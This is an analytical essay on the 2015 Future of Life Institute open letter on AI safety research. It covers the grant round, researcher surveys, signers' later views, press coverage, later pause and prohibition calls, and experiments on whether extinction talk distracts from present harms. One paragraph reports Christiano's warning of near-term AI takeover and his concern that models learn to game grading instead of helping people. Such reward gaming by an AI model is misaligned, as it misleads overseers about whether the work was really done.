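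Dietterich was still comparing the two in March 2015. *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), a university press release from that month, reports that he considered self-aware machines exterminating humanity more fiction than fact. He thought the biggest risk was that complex algorithms "may not always work". He also welcomed the new money for safety research, and later won some of it.

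### The 2015 grants

A panel of reviewers divided the money in FLI's first grant round. FLI received about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). In July it announced 37 winners and about $7 million in funding from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million.

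The table sorts 23 of the 37 projects by the aims in their published summaries. A project counts as long-term if its main subject is human-level, superhuman or self-improving AI. It counts as short-term if it deals with existing or expected systems, or with their legal and economic effects. The "both" row is for projects that could start with simpler systems or present policy but also concerned much more capable future AI.

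| Aim | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 11 | Machine learning that copes with changed conditions; liability for autonomous systems; robots that explain their decisions |
| Long-term | 7 | Toy models of corrigible agents; forecasts of human-level AI; complexity limits on superhuman AI |
| Both | 5 | Learning preferences from people who act irrationally; AI agents that police other agents |

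These 23 projects are not a random sample, and a different reader might classify several of them differently. Paul Christiano's project, for instance, is in the "both" row. He proposed that a system should do what its human operator would have done if consulted. This could help with a present-day assistant, but it matters more when the system's work is too complex for the operator to follow.

Long-term work may have received a larger share of the money than of the projects. The largest known award, $1.5 million, was over a fifth of the total and went to Bostrom for a policy research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported a much smaller grant of $49,310 for a year of forecasting work. Four conference and education grants totalled about $449,000.

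GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and it wanted breadth because nobody could yet tell which research would matter once AI became dangerous. It thought the panel had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or the existing safety field. It also said FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have driven away some strong applicants and left deep learning under-represented. That gap was unlucky because deep learning became the basis of almost all the systems people now worry about.

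The grants are fairly good evidence for the fourth premise. The donors had earmarked the money for AI safety, and short-term projects received a large share of it, so long-term research did not simply take funds from existing near-term work. But every long-term award used money that another applicant in the round could have received.

### What researchers said in surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI and 12% wanted less. The question covered risks of every kind, so the results don't distinguish support for near-term robustness from support for superintelligence control.

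Another question in the same survey presented Russell's account of the danger from highly capable systems with badly specified objectives. About 39% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only about 8% thought it more valuable to work on at that time than other problems in AI, while about 63% thought it less valuable, a view closer to Selman's than to Bostrom's.

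The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues, up from two in 2016. About 70% wanted more priority for safety research, compared with 48% in 2016. Russell's problem was placed in the top two categories of importance by 54%, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other AI problems. The wider pool makes the comparison with 2016 inexact, and AI Impacts, which helped run the surveys, had received one of FLI's grants. Still, the rise in support for safety research is large, and it came before the advances of the past three years.

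### Where the signers stand now

Bengio's view has changed the most. In March 2015 he told Popular Science that people in his field were worried about "the fear-mongering that is happening". He feared it would put off students and investors, and might lead someone to attack researchers. He has since warned a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, of the possibility of "creating monsters that could turn against humans". In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own. That October he, Hinton and Russell signed another FLI statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

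Christiano was a graduate student when he signed the 2015 letter, and later became a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) quotes his warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores, and that they are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. Other experts disagree with his forecast, but such a warning from someone with his experience makes it hard to argue that the risk is negligible.

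LeCun remains unconvinced that AI threatens humanity. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea was "complete B.S." He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, about a year later to start a company building AI that learns how the physical world works, because he doesn't expect language models alone to reach human-level intelligence.

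## How the press reported the letter

The first news reports gave little sign that the signers disagreed about superintelligence. Most headlines described a danger that scientists wanted to contain, though the articles were often more accurate.

### Five early reports

The table compares five news reports on the letter: the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*; Statt's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (2015), from the technology site CNET; AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015); Live Science's *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*; and Vice's *Artificial Intelligence Might Not Kill Us After All*.

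| Report | What the headline adds to the letter | People quoted | Short-term topics in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | A pledge, and restraint on research | Hawking, from December 2014 | Jobs |
| Statt | Machines as a threat to mankind | Nobody who worked on the letter | Self-driving cars, autonomous weapons |
| AFP | The word "safety" | Nobody | Autonomous weapons, liability for cars |
| Live Science | A warning about AI taking over | Hawking and Musk, from 2014 | Jobs, weapons, ethical behaviour of machines |
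| Vice | The idea that AI might kill everyone | Nobody | Jobs, liability, privacy, weapons |

"Rein in" is the worst mismatch of the five, because the signers recommended "expanded research". They also made no pledge. Yet the BBC's article explained that short-term research could look at how to stop smart systems putting millions of people out of work. Its long-term example was limiting the damage if an AI system in charge of infrastructure broke down, an ordinary reliability problem that would fit the short-term list just as well. The article touched on superintelligence only through Hawking, who had told the BBC a month earlier that AI could "spell the end of the human race".

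CNET's text was further from the letter. Statt began with a "sociopathic supercomputer", still decades away, and experts preparing for the day "when -- not if" machines become smarter than people. The letter doesn't predict this, and the priorities document claims only a non-negligible chance of it. Statt also wrote that the signers had pledged to coordinate progress so that AI doesn't grow beyond human control, but they made no such pledge. After mentioning warnings about "super-intelligent machines", Statt gave as examples of danger how a self-driving car might weigh the lives of cyclists against those of its passengers, and weapons that select their own targets. Both topics are on the short-term list, and neither requires superintelligence.

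At least one blogger took the story as news of an attempt to stop research and reposted it under a new title, *And just how do you stop every government or scientist...* (2015).

AFP's headline was fairer. Its report attributed three concerns to the letter: indiscriminate weapons, liability for self-driving cars and loss of control over AI systems. All three appear in the priorities document, two of them in its short-term half, so they were a reasonable sample for a very short report. Live Science also covered both halves, but under a much more alarming headline.

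Vice gave the most complete account, going through the short-term list, explaining the long-term one, and including the condition that makes long-term research worthwhile, a "non-negligible" chance of very capable AI. But its headline was written as if readers expected extinction. Gizmodo's article had a similar problem. Its writer, who had signed the letter, clearly said that the signers were "not calling for a ban" on AI research, but the headline was *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*.

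### The complaints

In a Popular Science article that same week, Erik Sofge called the letter "remarkably even-handed", described the BBC's headline as a falsehood, and complained that reporters kept quoting Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers, instead of interviewing the people behind the letter. FLI co-founder Krakovna told Sofge she was alarmed that the media had focused almost exclusively on superintelligence. FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people". Selman made much the same complaint about the popular press.

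Krakovna's description fits the headlines and the recycled quotations better than it fits the articles, because all five reports in the table mention at least one short-term topic. Many people read only the headlines, though, and would have missed these mentions.

In March, *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (Tilli, 2015) compared the letter with four headlines about it. Cecilia Tilli, an early signer who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the article for Slate. The headlines from Mashable, Live Science and New Scientist contained the words "warn" or "danger", and Wired's stated that AI "Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds". But Tilli's own summary was also stronger than the letter. She wrote that AI could be "extremely damaging", where the letter mentions only "potential pitfalls", and that the field's foremost goal was to build systems that act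 at or above human level, which the letter doesn't claim. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), her article referred to both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2013 report on which jobs computers might take over, so it touched on both the long-term and near-term research priorities.

Sofge was right about the letter but went too far in accusing journalists of lying. The BBC's reporter explained the research on unemployment, which someone trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to do. Sofge himself blamed speed, at least in part. Editors often write the headlines for other people's articles, which may be why the BBC's headline doesn't match its text.

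Sofge also wrote that researchers extremely concerned about superintelligence were "in the extreme minority", but he gave no figures. The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers makes this look doubtful. Few respondents thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, but far more considered it very important. Sofge's account also makes the long-term material sound like a small addition to the priorities document, although it takes up nearly half of the two lists.

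### Musk's donation

On 15 January, four days after the letter came out, Musk announced a $10 million gift for research grants that FLI would administer. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, quoted his reason for signing the letter, that "AI safety is important". In the video announcement he spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. The gift was very large for the field, worth about five years of combined spending by MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, whose annual budgets GiveWell put at about $1 million each.

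Sofge added an update to his article that day, saying he had underplayed FLI's interest in immediate action on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is". The second explanation is probably closer to the truth. Musk's gift is good evidence of what worried him, but FLI then spent much of the money on short-term projects. Sofge's original description of the letter needed no correction, because the donation didn't change what the signers had agreed to.

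### Whether FLI invited the framing

FLI described its mission as working "to mitigate existential risks facing humanity", and reporters used this description to explain who had published the letter. Vice quoted it, and the BBC paraphrased it as heading off "risks that could wipe out humanity". A passage by the writer Paul Ford, which Longreads (2015) reproduced, also quoted FLI's interest in risks from "the development of human-level artificial intelligence". An accurate report of the letter could therefore mention extinction just by describing the publisher.

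FLI's choice of advisers had a similar effect. The Register (2015) reported that Hawking and Musk sat on the institute's scientific advisory board alongside the actor Morgan Freeman. Hawking and Musk were less prominent in the list of signers, where most of the names above theirs belonged to AI researchers. But the two were far better known to the public, and both had made frightening statements about AI within the previous four months.

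The reporters' framing was understandable, since some signers used it too. In The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society not create threats*, Toby Walsh quoted Hawking's and Musk's warnings and then presented the letter as a response to "such concerns". These warnings are unlikely to be the full explanation, because FLI had been planning the Puerto Rico conference since at least the summer of 2014, before Musk called AI the "biggest existential threat" in October and before Hawking's December interview.

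FLI doesn't seem to have minded the coverage much, whatever Krakovna thought of it. Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, listed the BBC and CNET among the outlets around the world that had featured the letter, without complaint. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* later called the alarm about AI "as much a story about media relations as it is about technological change". That seems fair for the headlines of January 2015. The letter was mild, but FLI's mission and famous supporters made it easy to write alarming stories about it.

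### From research to prohibition

FLI's requests became more restrictive over time. In July 2015 it published another open letter, on autonomous weapons. WGBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) reported that more than 1,000 researchers had signed it and wanted an international treaty to ban such weapons. FLI's first call for a ban therefore concerned a topic on the short-term list.

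In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also called for work to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust, and specified that it was not proposing "a pause on AI development in general". The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. Selman and Krakovna, who in 2015 had both objected to the press's interest in superintelligence, signed this letter, which asks whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

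The October 2025 statement went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it. Russell objected to calling this a ban. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), quotes him describing it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The distinction matters in the long run because developers could lift the prohibition by meeting its conditions. But it would be a ban for a company that wants to build superintelligence now, so Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used the word reasonably.

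"Rein in" would have fairly described both later requests, but "AI research" would still have been too broad, since the 2023 letter covered only the largest training runs and the 2025 statement only superintelligence. Neither shows that FLI was hiding a wish for restrictions in 2015, because AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime and some signers had changed their minds.

FLI has also overstated a poll result. The 2025 press release reports a poll that FLI commissioned, in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". If that figure is everyone outside the 5%, it includes people who were undecided or wanted only modest regulation.

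### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

The 2023 letter set off a dispute between people who worked on present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, and people who worked on keeping future AI under control. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes stereotypes of the two groups, which it calls Ethics and Alignment, and argues against them. Ethics complained that extinction talk diverted money, talent and regulators' attention from people AI was already harming. Alignment sometimes denied that resources were imbalanced in this way, and compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The main underlying disagreement was about how likely AI systems were to escape human control. The paper also notes that frightening stories bring media companies readers and revenue, an incentive Sofge had complained about eight years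 earlier.

FLI denied that it was neglecting present problems. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation and effects on labour among the harms that "merit work to solve", and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". FLI has kept working on some present problems. In September 2026, for example, it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. Others were unconvinced in 2023. *Nature* told readers that year to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial to which *Big bang, low bar* responds.

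*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether such talk changes what the public worries about. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening texts about existential risks, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in writing style from affecting the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

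The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings, with the length of each scale in brackets. A dash means the article gives no result.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (1–5) | – | +0.25 (1–5); +0.31 (1–10) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (1–5) | – | +0.12 (1–5); +0.14 (1–10) |
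| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (1–10) | +0.07 (1–10) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (1–10) | +0.11 (1–10) |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, only three results in the table were clearly significant, the 0.28, the 0.25 and the 0.18. The first two show that the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly 6–7% of the scale's length. The third goes against the distraction claim, since people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

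Only the −0.42 result in the second study supports the claim. It narrowly missed significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. In the third study, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The article's title slightly overstates these results. Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, went further and treated the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

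The experiments can't prove that, because the claim is also about money and space. Participants could worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a funder who spends $1 million on studying superintelligence can't also spend it on studying biased hiring software. The experiments also measured opinions after a single reading, and years of coverage could have different effects.

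The figures in the table compare people who read stories about extinction with people who read no stories. They show the effect of adding such a story, but not of replacing a story about present harms with one about extinction. An editor's choice between the two may affect public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The BBC illustrated its 2015 report with a clip of Hawking warning that machines would supersede humans, and a survey of its readers could not show what the BBC would have used instead.
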